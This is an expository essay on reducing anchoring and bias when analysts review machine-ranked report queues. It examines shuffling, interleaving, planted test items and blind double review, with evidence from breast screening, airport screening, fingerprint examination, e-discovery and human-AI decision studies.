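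An agency shouldn't copy this method for a triage queue. The program needed a model's prediction of how good each item was. A simpler rule, which alternated strong and weak items, used the same predictions and gained only about three points. In a triage queue, those predictions would be the machine's own estimates. An analyst who noticed that weak reports tended to follow strong ones could guess the machine's estimate for the next report, which shuffling is meant to hide.

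Other studies confirm that neighboring items affect ratings. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (2017), examined three sets of crowd workers' judgments and found that a poor item sometimes raised the rating of the next one and sometimes lowered it. Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022) report effects of anchoring, fatigue, time of day and day of the week among crowd workers who label Bing search results for Microsoft.

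Judgments can depend on the whole set of items as well as the item just before. In the laboratory study *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification*, Roegiest and Cormack (2016) had people judge the same documents mixed in with different sets of other documents. People judged 42% of the documents relevant when the surrounding ones were those a classifier had rated most likely to be relevant, and 54% when the surrounding ones were a random sample or ones the classifier was unsure about. A document apparently seems more relevant when the documents around it are less relevant. This is another reason to be careful about shuffling all 1,000 reports, since 98% of the reports around each one would be irrelevant and analysts might lower their standard for what to pass on.

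Shuffling the queue separately for each analyst turns these influences into random error, though it doesn't remove them. In a sorted queue, strong-looking reports always follow other strong-looking reports, so any influence from neighbors pushes the same reports in the same direction every time. In a shuffled queue, the report at rank 150 may follow a strong report for one analyst and a weak one for another, so an agency can reduce the error by having a second person read the report. A second reading helps less if everyone receives the same shuffled list, because every analyst then reads that report after the same neighbor and their errors will tend to match.

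### Blocks small enough to finish

Shuffling leads analysts to open fewer relevant reports almost entirely because they leave batches unfinished, so the solution is to shuffle smaller batches. The software can cut the sorted queue into batches of 50, shuffle the reports within each batch, and present the batches in order of rank. Analysts who stop after 150 reports will have finished three batches and opened 13.9 relevant reports on average, the same as in the sorted queue.

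An analyst who stops in the middle of a shuffled block still opens fewer relevant reports on average than in sorted order if those reports thin out within the block, as they probably would in a real queue. In the earlier case, the first 50 reports hold 7 relevant ones and the next 50 hold 5. With a single block of 100, an analyst who stops after 50 reports opens 6 relevant ones on average, compared with 7 in sorted order. With blocks of 50, the same analyst finishes the first block and opens all 7. Stopping after 25 reports would lose only about half a relevant report on average if the 25 highest-ranked reports hold 4 of the 7.

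Shuffling within blocks hides rank only partly. An analyst on the fourth block knows that the machine ranked those reports between 151 and 200. A score band gives much the same information, which is useful because relevant reports are rarer there. The analyst can't tell whether a report came first or last in its block. Smaller blocks reveal rank more precisely, and with blocks of ten the list is almost sorted. The best size is therefore the largest block that an analyst can reliably finish in one sitting.

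Reading one block per sitting also helps when standards change during a session. The mammogram readers' recall rate rose again after rest, to 4.7% after a break of at least 20 minutes and about 5% after a night off. If an analyst begins each block fresh, the reports at ranks 151–200 no longer come at the end of a long session, when standards may be strictest. Shuffling then keeps any change in standards within the sitting from following the order of the scores.

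Some blocks will go unfinished because analysts get called away. Skipping the leftover reports does little harm in a sorted queue, where they are the lowest-ranked in the block, but in a shuffled block they are a random sample. If an analyst stops after 40 reports of the first block, the remaining ten include 1.2 relevant reports on average, compared with about 0.4 in ten reports from the fourth block. The software should therefore put the leftovers at the start of the next sitting, before it opens a new block.

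## Does mixing in unranked items help?

Shuffling changes the order in which analysts read reports, but they still read only those the machine ranked highly. Interleaving adds an unmarked random sample of reports that fell below the cutoff or that the machine could not score.

An agency might mix unranked reports into the queue to find ones the machine missed, or to stop analysts from assuming that every report in the queue is important. Counting is enough to judge how well this finds missed reports, but judging whether it reduces anchoring takes evidence about how analysts treat the rest of the queue, which is much scarcer.

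The document-review company Kroll Ontrack patented a version of this mixing for lawyers. The patent, *Electronic Review of Documents* (Naslund, Thompson and Lewis, 2016), describes a batch of 100 documents, the 90 with the highest scores and 10 from a random sample. Reviewers see them in random order, without scores. The inventors list intelligence analysis among the possible uses and write that the mixing "minimizes reviewer bias", but this is an expectation about the design, not a measured result.

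The random reports have to be unmarked. An analyst who saw the label "random sample" would know that only about one such report in 200 matters and would probably skim it, which would defeat the purpose of the sample. A missing score or a place at the end of the list would also give the reports away, so interleaving works only with hidden scores and a shuffled order.

Professionals may not notice well-disguised additions. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, researchers slipped test mammograms into the normal workload of a practice with 14 radiologists, and none reported recognizing one. Reports may be harder to disguise, since an analyst who covers one region would notice a report about another.

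Hiding where a report came from also has a drawback. The detail from the earlier examples is ten times as common in relevant reports as in irrelevant ones. An analyst who finds it in a report from a mixed queue should estimate about a 45% chance that the report is relevant, but if the report was one of the random ones, the right estimate is 5%. Analysts will therefore recommend some pointless follow-ups. The software records which reports were random, so whoever approves the follow-up can take that into account.

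### What 20 random reports cost

Suppose the software replaces the reports at ranks 181–200 with 20 random reports from below rank 200. The analysts lose one relevant report and gain an average of 0.1, because only 4 of the 800 lower-ranked reports are relevant. About nine times in ten, the random sample contains no relevant reports.

The table shows the effect of replacing different numbers of reports, starting from the bottom of the top 200. The last column gives the share of relevant reports that analysts would have to recognize in the mixed queue to find as many as in the ordinary queue, assuming they recognize 80% of those in the ordinary queue.

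| Random reports in the 200 | Relevant reports opened | Recognition rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 80% |
| 10 | 15.6 | 82% |
| 20 | 15.1 | 85% |
| 50 | 14.1 | 91% |
| 100 | 12.5 | Impossible (over 100%) |

Interleaving 20 reports is therefore worthwhile only if it makes analysts noticeably better at judging the other 180. If rank anchoring would have made them dismiss the relevant report between ranks 181 and 200 anyway, they lose nothing by not seeing it. But interleaving requires a shuffled queue, and shuffling alone might have led them to recognize that report as relevant.

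An agency could also add the 20 reports to the queue without removing any. Analysts would then keep all 16 relevant reports, but at three minutes per report they would need another hour.

### Measuring what the machine missed

An agency can estimate how many relevant reports its analysts never open by checking a random sample from below the cutoff. In the invented queue, a sample of 20 covers one-fortieth of the 800 reports below the cutoff, so each relevant report in the sample represents about 40 of the 800.

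The estimate takes a long time to become useful. After 50 queues, analysts would have read 1,000 random reports and found about five relevant ones, which implies four missed reports per queue, with a margin of error from about one to nine. Reading the sample would have taken 50 hours, and analysts would have skipped about 50 relevant reports at ranks 181–200 to find those five. The agency could notice if the machine began to miss ten times as many reports, but probably not if it missed twice as many.

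If the model learns from analysts' decisions, the sample also gives it examples from below the cutoff. Without them, nothing corrects the model when it wrongly ranks a whole kind of report low. In the Kroll Ontrack design, reviewers' decisions on the random documents help retrain the model. The right proportion of random documents then depends partly on which mix improves the model fastest.

Naslund and colleagues also use the sample to decide when lawyers can stop reading. In their example, a random sample of 10,000 from a million documents contains 500 that are responsive, meaning the other side in the lawsuit has asked for them. The whole collection should therefore contain about 50,000 responsive documents, give or take 4,250. Reviewers who have found 47,000 could stop because the number still missing might be zero, though it might also be more than 7,000. Oddly, a smaller sample lets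 reviewers stop sooner because its margin is wider. With a sample of 1,000, they could stop after finding about 36,500.

A court order in an American antitrust case about chicken sets out a stricter procedure. Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a federal magistrate judge, required each party to check its work once it believed it had found nearly all the responsive documents. If the party had used software to choose which documents people read, it had to draw three random samples:

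- 500 documents from those that the review had identified as responsive
- 500 documents that a human reviewer had rejected
- 2,000 documents that the software had excluded, so that nobody had read them

The party then combined the 3,000 documents into one set. A lawyer who knew the case judged each one without being told its group or previous coding. If people had read every document, there was no third group, and the party drew 2,500 documents from the rejected ones.

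The lawyer's judgments give an estimate of recall, the share of all responsive documents that the review found:

recall = found ÷ (found + wrongly rejected + never read)

Each of the three terms is the size of the group multiplied by the share of its sample that the lawyer called responsive. If the software had excluded 800,000 documents, each responsive document in a sample of 2,000 would add 400 to the estimate of what the review missed. A lawyer who knew that a document came from this group would expect it to be unimportant, and each doubtful document dismissed for that reason would lower the estimate by 400. The party being checked also chose the lawyer and had an interest in a high recall figure. Hiding each document's source prevents the lawyer from singling out the documents that most affect the estimate in order to favor that party.

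The mixing also keeps responsive documents from becoming too rare in the set. If most of the 500 documents already coded as responsive were coded correctly, about one in six documents the lawyer reads will be responsive. A lawyer who read only the excluded documents might go through hundreds without finding one.

The procedure has a gap because Gilbert allowed parties to choose a lawyer who had worked on the original review and might remember some of the documents. He considered an estimated recall of 70% to 80% consistent with an adequate review, but he didn't make any number decisive. If the missed documents were important and not just duplicates, the party had to continue its review and possibly repeat the check.

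The same check would work on the invented queue, on a smaller scale. Suppose analysts forwarded 35 reports, 15 of them relevant, and wrongly dismissed one of the other 165. An expert rereads all 200, along with a random sample of 200 from the 800 that nobody opened. Each relevant report in the sample counts as four, so if there is one, estimated recall is 15 ÷ (15 + 1 + 4), or 75%, which matches the true recall. But about three times in ten the sample would contain no relevant report, and the estimate would be 94%. If it contained two, the estimate would be 63%. An agency would have to pool many queues before trusting the figure.

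This kind of interleaving happens after the analysts have finished, so it doesn't make their first judgments more independent. It can reveal that they judged badly, and it keeps the expert who checks them from knowing the machine's assessment.

### Planted threats in airport screening

Airports insert test items during screeners' normal work. In threat image projection, software adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that the software typically does this to 1–4% of bags. Screeners who press a button to report a threat learn immediately whether it was projected. If it was, they look at the bag again without it. Otherwise, staff inspect the bag.

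The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested something similar for radar monitors.

Threat image projection adds items that the airport knows to be threats, whereas interleaving adds items that are almost certainly irrelevant. The airport can therefore count how many of the added threats screeners miss. Seeing threats more often may also keep screeners alert.

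Buser and colleagues tested whether results on projected threats measure real skill. They analyzed 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of the covert items, and those who did better on the projected threats also did better on the covert tests. A screener one standard deviation above average on projected threats would catch roughly 85% of covert items.

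The airport needed many tests to judge an individual screener. With about 100 projected threats per screener, around 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was noise. That is enough to compare groups. Decisions with consequences for individuals, such as compulsory retraining, call for 90%, which would have required 357 projected threats per screener per half-year at the start of the study and 728 by the end, more than any screener saw. An agency that put 20 test reports in each analyst's daily queue would have 100 per analyst after a week.

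The projected threats were easier to find than the real ones. An earlier study found that screeners considered about a third of such images unrealistic. Scores also rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners improved or came to recognize the images. Invented intelligence reports would probably have the same weaknesses, and analysts might pass them to colleagues before learning that they were false. Old reports that turned out to matter would look more realistic, though experienced analysts might remember them.

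Buser and colleagues did not compare screening with and without projected threats, so their study can't show that the system improves detection. Experiments in other settings give some reason to think it could. *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding* (Mackie, Wylie and Smith, 1994) tested adding artificial signals to sonar displays and telling operators how they were doing. With both in place, people detected targets markedly faster, spent more time looking at the display and raised modestly more false alarms. A final experiment with trained sonar operators confirmed the benefit.

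Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to find a letter T among similar shapes. Only 10% of the displays contained a T. In some sessions the researchers added 50 displays, followed by feedback, to the 250 ordinary ones. For about half of the students, all the added displays contained a T and were scattered through the session, which raised the share of displays with a T to 25%. Students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays in sessions that included added displays, and false alarms stayed rare.

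The benefit was narrow. In the next experiment, students looked for either a T or an O, and they improved on each letter according to how often it appeared in the added displays. An agency that planted reports about one kind of threat might therefore make analysts better at spotting only that kind. A later experiment suggested that students improved because they came to expect more targets, not because of the feedback. Mackie and colleagues, however, found that the higher signal rate alone did not explain their operators' improvement.

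Planted items may also be no better than a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people check the images.

In the invented queue, replacing ranks 181–200 with 20 planted relevant reports would raise the share of relevant reports on the screen from 8% to 17.5%. Replacing them with 20 random reports would lower it to 7.6%. The evidence for planted threats therefore doesn't support mixing in random reports, because the two designs change analysts' expectations in opposite directions.

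### What happens when relevant items are rare

People often miss rare things when they search for them, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of images and 30% when they appeared in 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too. Wolfe's team tried seven remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but these also increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

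The low-prevalence effect is a serious objection to mixing in random reports, because they make relevant ones rarer. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a consistent finding that rarity mainly makes people demand more evidence before they report a target, and has little effect on their ability to recognize one.

Telling people whether they were right seems to matter a great deal. In a large online study of skin lesions, volunteers who received feedback became more cautious about calling a lesion diseased when disease was rare, while those without feedback became, if anything, slightly less cautious, according to *How one block of trials influences the next*. Caruso and colleagues describe similar results for spotting road hazards and identifying abnormal blood cells. One explanation is that people who get feedback keep learning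 that "nothing here" was the right answer, whereas people without it begin to doubt their own standard and loosen it.

Analysts in a triage queue seldom get quick feedback. Security staff who check identity documents also seldom get it because, as *When experience does not promote expertise* points out, nobody would need the human check if the right answer were already known. The rarity of relevant reports may therefore affect analysts less than it affects laboratory students who are told after every answer whether it was correct.

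The closest evidence about queues comes from computer security. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), 51 volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, recruited mainly through computing courses and mailing lists, acted as junior security analysts. Each reviewed 50 alarms about logins from two distant places within a short time, such as Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart. They had to escalate each alarm or dismiss it as harmless, for example because the user had a virtual private network. Nobody told them how reliable the system was or whether their answers were right.

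| | Half of the alarms false | 86% of the alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms among the 50 | 25 | 7 |
| Median share of true alarms that people escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Median share of escalated alarms that were true (precision) | 80% | 33% |
| Median time for all the alarms | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

Precision was 47 percentage points lower in the group with more false alarms, and that group took 40% longer. The difference in the share of true alarms caught was small enough to be due to chance.

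Most of the fall in precision occurred because showing people more false alarms leads to more mistaken escalations, even if they judge each alarm just as well. On average, participants in the first group escalated 78% of the true alarms and roughly 28% of the false ones. If they had judged 7 true and 43 false alarms the same way, only 31% of the alarms they escalated would have been true, close to the 33% in the second group.

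The experiment doesn't rule out that people miss more true alarms when these are rare. On average, participants caught 78% of true alarms in the first group and 69% in the second, where true alarms were rare, though the medians did not show this drop. People in the second group saw only seven true alarms each, so one miss changed a person's score by 14 points, and an experiment of this size could easily fail to detect a real effect. In a study of phishing emails, people missed more malicious messages as these became rarer, but the effect appeared only when 99% of the messages were harmless.

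In the invented queue, replacing 20 of the top 200 reports with random ones would hardly change any of this. The share of irrelevant reports would rise from 92% to 92.5%. For an analyst who judged reports the way the first group judged alarms, precision would fall from 19.5% to 18.5%. Low prevalence is therefore a weak argument against replacing a tenth of the queue with random reports, though it is a strong argument against replacing most of it.

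Irrelevant items may even be useful. *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (Roden, 2019), the thesis that first reported the alarm experiment, suggests that a steady supply of false alarms teaches analysts what normal activity looks like, so abnormal activity stands out. The experiment did not test this. Analysts in the invented queue would also have enough irrelevant reports to learn from already, since they read 184 of them.

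### Would interleaving reduce anchoring?

Interleaving should matter most where nearly everything in the queue is relevant. If 160 of 200 reports mattered, an analyst could easily start forwarding whatever came up. Replacing 20 of the 200 with random reports would cut the relevant share from 80% to 72% and give the analyst a reason to check each one. In the invented queue, analysts reject more than nine reports for every one that matters, so they are unlikely to assume every report is important. Knowing that a tenth of the reports are random barely changes the odds that any particular one is relevant.

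Analysts would also have to recognize more of the relevant reports, 85% instead of 80% in the table above. A warning that some reports are random encourages doubt, which reduces false alarms more readily than it helps analysts find relevant reports.

An agency could accept fewer finds in exchange for fewer false alarms. With recognition fixed at 80%, replacing 20 reports with random ones loses about 0.7 of a find per queue. If the agency considers a find worth nine false alarms, analysts would have to raise six or seven fewer false alarms to make up for the loss. They raised 20 in the earlier example, so that would be a cut of about a third, which is a lot to expect from 20 random reports.

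There is some evidence for an effect in the other direction. In the laboratory study by Roegiest and Cormack, people judged the same documents relevant more often when they appeared among random documents than among highly ranked ones. An earlier experiment by Mark Smucker and Chandra Jethani had a similar result with lists that contained few relevant documents. Roegiest reports in *On Design and Evaluation of High-Recall Retrieval Systems for Electronic Discovery* that the surrounding documents made no substantial difference to how long people took. This contrast could help analysts recognize doubtful but relevant reports, but it could equally lead them to forward more irrelevant ones. The experiments compared whole sets of documents chosen in different ways, so mixing in one random report in ten would create a much weaker contrast.

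None of these studies shows that interleaving reduces anchoring. To test it, researchers could have two groups of analysts read the same 180 reports with the scores hidden. Each group's queue would also include 20 other reports, drawn from ranks 181–200 for the first group and at random from below rank 200 for the second, and each queue would be shuffled. The researchers would then compare the groups' verdicts on the 180 shared reports. If the second group forwarded fewer irrelevant reports and just as many relevant ones, interleaving would have improved its judgment. If it forwarded fewer of both, it might only have become stricter. A third group could read the second group's queue without being told about the random reports, which would show whether any difference came from the reports themselves or from knowing about them.

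No published experiment appears to have made this comparison, which would take many hours of reading. Each queue has only 15 relevant reports in the top 180, and researchers would need about 1,000 verdicts on relevant reports in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in recognition from 80% to 85%. That means about 65 analysts per group, each reading a full queue, and more if analysts differ as much as the security staff who disagreed over identical alerts. Having each analyst work through several queues of both kinds would reduce the number of people needed, but not the hours of reading.

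## Does a blind second review catch more?

Blind review adds a second analyst, whereas hiding scores, shuffling and interleaving aim to improve one analyst's judgment. How much the second analyst helps depends on whether the two make different mistakes.

Suppose each analyst misses 20% of the relevant reports. If their errors are independent, the second analyst also misses 20% of the reports the first one missed, so together they miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If the second analyst copies the first, the second review catches nothing more and they still miss 20%.

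Blinding prevents copying, but it can't make errors fully independent, because some reports are hard for everyone. Suppose half of the relevant reports are so plain that nobody misses them, and each analyst misses 40% of the other half. Each analyst then misses 20% overall, and both miss the same 8% (half of 0.4 × 0.4), twice the 4% expected if their errors were independent. A ranking that both analysts can see may have a similar effect.

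### Who wins a disagreement

An agency also needs a rule for when the two analysts disagree. The table applies several rules to the 200 reports that analysts open in the invented queue, 16 of which are relevant. It assumes that each analyst recognizes 80% of the relevant reports and raises 20 false alarms, and that their errors are independent except where the second analyst copies the first.

| Procedure | Relevant reports found | False alarms | Extra readings |
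|---|---|---|---|
| One analyst | 12.8 | 20 | 0 |
| Second analyst copies the first | 12.8 | 20 | 200 |
| Two blind analysts, forward if either wants to | 15.4 | 38 | 200 |
| Two blind analysts, a third settles disagreements | 14.3 | 6 | 241 |
| Second analyst checks only forwarded reports, both must agree | 10.2 | 2 | 33 |

A pair of analysts finds the largest number of relevant reports when either one can forward a report, but this nearly doubles the false alarms. Adding a third analyst loses about one relevant report and removes most of the false alarms. Having the second analyst check only the reports the first one forwarded takes little work, but the second analyst can only remove reports, so the pair finds fewer relevant ones than a single analyst would.

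### Two readers for each mammogram

The best evidence on blinding comes from breast screening, because European guidelines recommend that two people read every mammogram. A screening program in the south of the Netherlands alternated monthly between showing the second reader the first reader's decision and hiding it. The comparison covered 87,487 mammograms taken between 2009 and 2011. The program recalled a woman for further tests if either reader wanted to.

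The results, published in 2015, appear below per 1,000 women screened. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) summarizes the main findings, and the biopsy figures come from *Comparison of the diagnostic workup of women referred* (Weber, Klompenhouwer and colleagues, 2015).

| Per 1,000 women | Second reader blinded | Second reader not blinded |
|---|---|---|
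| Cancers found at screening | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Cancers that surfaced before the next screening | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Women recalled | 33 | 29 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 26 | 22 |
| Biopsies | 15.6 | 12.6 |

The program found 83% of the cancers that came to light at screening or in the following two years when the second reader was blinded, compared with 76% without blinding. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although the difference in cancers found at screening could be. The second reader examined every mammogram either way, so blinding added no reading, but it led to about four more recalls and three more biopsies per 1,000 women. More than two of those three biopsies found no cancer.

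In England, blinding was associated with fewer recalls. Cooper and colleagues used data on 1,119,191 women from the English trial of reading order described earlier. For about a third of them, the second reader did not know the first reader's decision. After any disagreements were settled, the program recalled 3.96% of women in the blinded group and 4.16% in the other group. It found cancer in 0.88% and 0.86% respectively, a difference that could be chance.

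The English and Dutch programs handle disagreements differently. In the Netherlands, one reader's concern was enough for a recall, so a blinded second reader could only add recalls. In England, a third reader or a group settles disagreements. Second readers there rejected 38.6% of the first reader's recalls when they were blinded and 33.0% when they could see the first reader's decisions. When a second reader agreed with a doubtful recall, the woman did not get the third opinion that might have spared her further tests. The two results therefore match the table above, where forwarding a case when either analyst flags it raises false alarms and adding a third analyst reduces them.

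The Dutch researchers later tested the English rule on their own data by having a third reader decide the disputed mammograms in retrospect. With blinded reading, this would have lowered the recall rate from 3.3% to 2.2% and the number of cancers found from 7.4 to 6.8 per 1,000 women. Blinded reading still did slightly better than unblinded reading on both measures.

The English data are weaker evidence than the Dutch, because most centers either always blinded the second reader or never did. Centers that blinded may have had better readers. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded (5.09% against 5.35%), which copying can't explain because they had no earlier decision to copy. But the pattern held within the six centers that used both methods.

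The Dutch gain must have come mostly from women whom the first reader had passed and the second reader flagged, unless first readers also flagged more women in the blinded months. But English second readers flagged about 1.7% of the women whom the first reader had passed, whether or not they could see that decision. Seeing the first reader's decision made them more likely to agree with a recall, but not with a dismissal. Blinding might therefore not have helped an English center find more cancers under the Dutch rule. Neither study explains the difference, so an agency can't assume that blinding will recover reports that the first analyst dismissed.

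Even blinded readers' misses are far from independent. In the English blinded group, the first readers flagged 74% of the cancers that came to light within three years, and the second readers flagged 78%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 6%, but screening failed to detect 19%. Third readers wrongly dismissed some of these, and others were too small to see or grew later. Reviewers can likewise all miss the importance of an intelligence report if the fact that makes it important only emerges a month later.

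A second reader also yields less than the first. In a Dutch study, *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, adding the second reader raised the number of cancers found from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 women and the share of women recalled from 3.0% to 3.6%. That is between seven and eight more recalls for each extra cancer, compared with about five recalls per cancer for the first reader alone.

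### When the second reader may look

In Scottish breast cancer screening, the second reader starts out blinded but can choose to see the first reader's opinion and identity. de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, analyzed 83,265 of these screenings by 11 readers. Second readers agreed more often with colleagues more experienced than themselves and less often with less experienced ones. Four of the ten readers the researchers could test agreed with the same partners to a different degree depending on who read first, which differences in skill alone wouldn't explain.

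The records didn't show who had looked at the first opinion, so the link to copying is an inference. De Vries and colleagues found no harm to detection or recall rates, but they had too few cancers per pair of readers to rule out harm. Higher agreement saved work. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, a pair that scored 0.8 sent 36 fewer cases per 1,000 to a third reader than a pair that scored 0.4. A manager could easily mistake that saving for a sign of quality.

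They suggest that new readers might start as unblinded second readers to learn. For a triage queue, it would be safer to show junior analysts the senior verdict only after they have recorded their own. They would still learn from it, and the agency would have an independent second judgment.

Software has made blinding simple. Before Dutch screening went digital, full blinding was too complex for everyday practice, according to *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*. The English system now replaces the first reader's opinion with the word "Entered". The second reader could still find the opinion in the paper notes, although Cooper and colleagues think few have the time. Analysts have more ways to learn a first reviewer's opinion, such as a comment on the file or a remark from a colleague.

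### How the Dutch police check a fingerprint match

The National Police of the Netherlands has built blind review into its fingerprint search software. Elsewhere, a second examiner usually verifies the first one's conclusion, often knowing what it was. Gibb and Riemen describe how a passing comment such as "here is an easy identification" can influence the verifier, and how hard it can be to contradict a respected senior colleague. Several examiners endorsed the Mayfield error, which shows that adding more people doesn't by itself protect against mistakes.

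The Dutch workflow separates the tasks:

1. An examiner who knows the case assesses the quality of the crime-scene print and decides how thorough the search should be. Later examiners see little more than a case number, and the software doesn't give them cases from their own region.
2. An examiner starts the search, using features of the print that the software has marked, but does not judge the results.
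3. A different examiner goes through the candidate list. If no candidate matches, this examiner corrects the marked features by hand and searches again. If that also fails, another examiner can repeat the process.
4. If an examiner finds a match, two more examiners each compare the two prints without access to the other's work. They must complete and lock their analysis of the crime-scene print before the database print appears. They mark in blue any feature that they noticed only after seeing the database print.
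5. If these two disagree, three more examiners analyze the prints separately and then meet. One of them chairs the discussion, but nobody has seniority. If they still can't agree, the most cautious opinion stands.

A disputed print can therefore pass through eight examiners. The police unit on the case often decides that the last step isn't worth the labor because other prints have already identified the same person.

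Most second reviews cover only declared matches, but examiners miss matches far more often than they declare false ones. Gibb and Riemen cite an American test in which examiners wrongly excluded 7.5% of true matches and wrongly identified 0.1% of non-matches, and they report similar rates in Dutch operations. The repeat search in the third step addresses the more common error. Searching with different features also produces a new candidate list, so the next examiner isn't rereading the ranking that failed the first time. A triage system could do something similar by having a different model score the reports that analysts dismissed.

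The blinding is incomplete because the two examiners in the fourth step take their prints from a queue reserved for possible matches, so they can infer that a colleague has already seen a possible match. Mixing in some pairs that don't match, as the court order in the chicken case did with documents, would make that inference less reliable and show how often examiners accept a wrong candidate.

The examiner who searches the candidate list still sees the scores and the order, and a match that this examiner overlooks never reaches the blind comparison. The police are still only considering removing the scores and shuffling the list. Gibb and Riemen want research on how much this would affect examiners' results and daily work.

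The effect of shuffling on daily work is a fair concern. If the software puts 95% of matches first in a list of 15, an examiner who stops at the match compares roughly one to two candidates on average, versus eight if the list is shuffled. Shuffling changes nothing when the list contains no match, because the examiner has to reject every candidate anyway.

Gibb and Riemen present the workflow as a benchmark for other forces but give no accuracy figures from before and after the change. The case for it therefore rests on the sound principles behind its design rather than on evidence that it has reduced errors.

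### Using the machine as one of the reviewers

Having two people read everything takes a lot of reviewer time. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) examine a procedure that takes less, which they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without seeing the AI's answer, and that verdict is final.

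They compared this with the usual arrangement, in which the AI advises and one person decides. They reanalyzed 10 datasets from earlier experiments, with 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people. In four of the datasets, doctors judged skin lesions or growths in the bowel. The others involved deepfakes, news headlines, online reviews and predictions of whether offenders would be rearrested.

The tree was more accurate in all 10, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. Pooled across the datasets, the gain was 4.45 points, with a margin of error of less than a point. Berger and colleagues' averages imply roughly the following results for every 100 cases:

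| | Cases | Right with AI advice | Right with the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and AI agree, both right | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Person and AI agree, both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| They disagree, AI right | 21 | 7 | 15 |
| They disagree, AI wrong | 13 | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 73 | 77 |

The tree gains because people usually keep their first answer. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time. A second person, who had no earlier answer to defend, independently reached the AI's answer in 71% of such cases.

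When the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than a person with AI advice. People who received wrong advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, but the second person in the tree overruled the AI only 47% of the time. That is below chance, even though people were right about 69% of the time overall. People tend to make mistakes on the same cases as an AI, so the errors were correlated even though the judgments were separate. With fully independent errors, the tree would have been right about 81% of the time instead of 77%, which is also the AI's average accuracy. The tree beat the AI on some datasets but only came closer to it on others.

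On these figures, the tree beats AI advice unless the AI is wrong more than about 47% of the time. In the earlier invented queue, the labels "relevant" for the top 100 reports and "not relevant" for the next 100 are wrong 46% of the time, so the tree would have almost no advantage there in plain accuracy.

An agency cares more about missed reports, though. If analysts made the errors assumed earlier, independently of the machine, the tree would find 14.1 of the 16 relevant reports, almost as many as two analysts with a third to settle disagreements. It would need 94 extra readings instead of 241, saving more than seven hours at three minutes per reading. But it would leave 19 false alarms instead of 6, because nobody double-checks an irrelevant report when an analyst agrees with the machine's mistaken label.

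In the datasets, the person and the AI disagreed on 20% to 49% of cases, so the tree needed between 1.2 and 1.5 people per case. This is more human effort than AI advice requires, and some of the gain may come from the extra human judgment. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the best staff for the disagreements. A tiebreaker from the top third of performers made the tree 6 to 17 points more accurate than AI advice, depending on the first person's skill. A tiebreaker from the bottom third made it 1 to 3 points less accurate than AI advice.

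The main limit of the reanalysis is that its teams were simulated. Berger and colleagues took judgments that people had made without AI and combined them in every possible pair. A real tiebreaker would know that a colleague and the machine had disagreed, and might try harder or guess which was more likely to be right. A first reviewer who knows that someone else will settle the difficult cases might also take less care. These effects could strengthen or weaken the result, and only an experiment with real teams could measure them.

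The procedure also depends on people who can do the task unaided. When people had to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right only 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time. On this task, the AI's advice sometimes beat the tree when the screen also explained the advice or stated the AI's accuracy. In the 16 comparisons with such advice, the tree was clearly better in 11 and worse in three, all three on hotel reviews. An agency should therefore check that its analysts can recognize relevant reports without the score before it relies on them to break ties.

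### Will the first analyst reconsider?

An agency could return a disputed report to the analyst who first judged it instead of paying for another reviewer. This works only if people revise their verdicts when they should. In *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2024), 108 computer science researchers each reviewed an invented paper in a mock conference review process.

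Half of the participants saw the paper with its main figure frozen on the first frame, which made the method seem only 0.02 points better than the baseline on a five-point scale. After they submitted their scores, the experimenter blamed a technical fault and asked them to reload the page. The figure then played in full and showed an improvement of about 0.4 points, and they could revise their scores. The other half saw the working figure from the start.

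| Average score | Broken figure, first scores | Broken figure, revised scores | Working figure from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Quality of the evidence (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

If reviewers had anchored on their first scores, their revised scores would have stayed lower than those of the group that saw the working figure. The remaining differences were well within the range of chance. But the revised overall scores closed only three-quarters of the gap, and the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. It also used a single paper, and reviewers' scores varied more than the researchers had expected.

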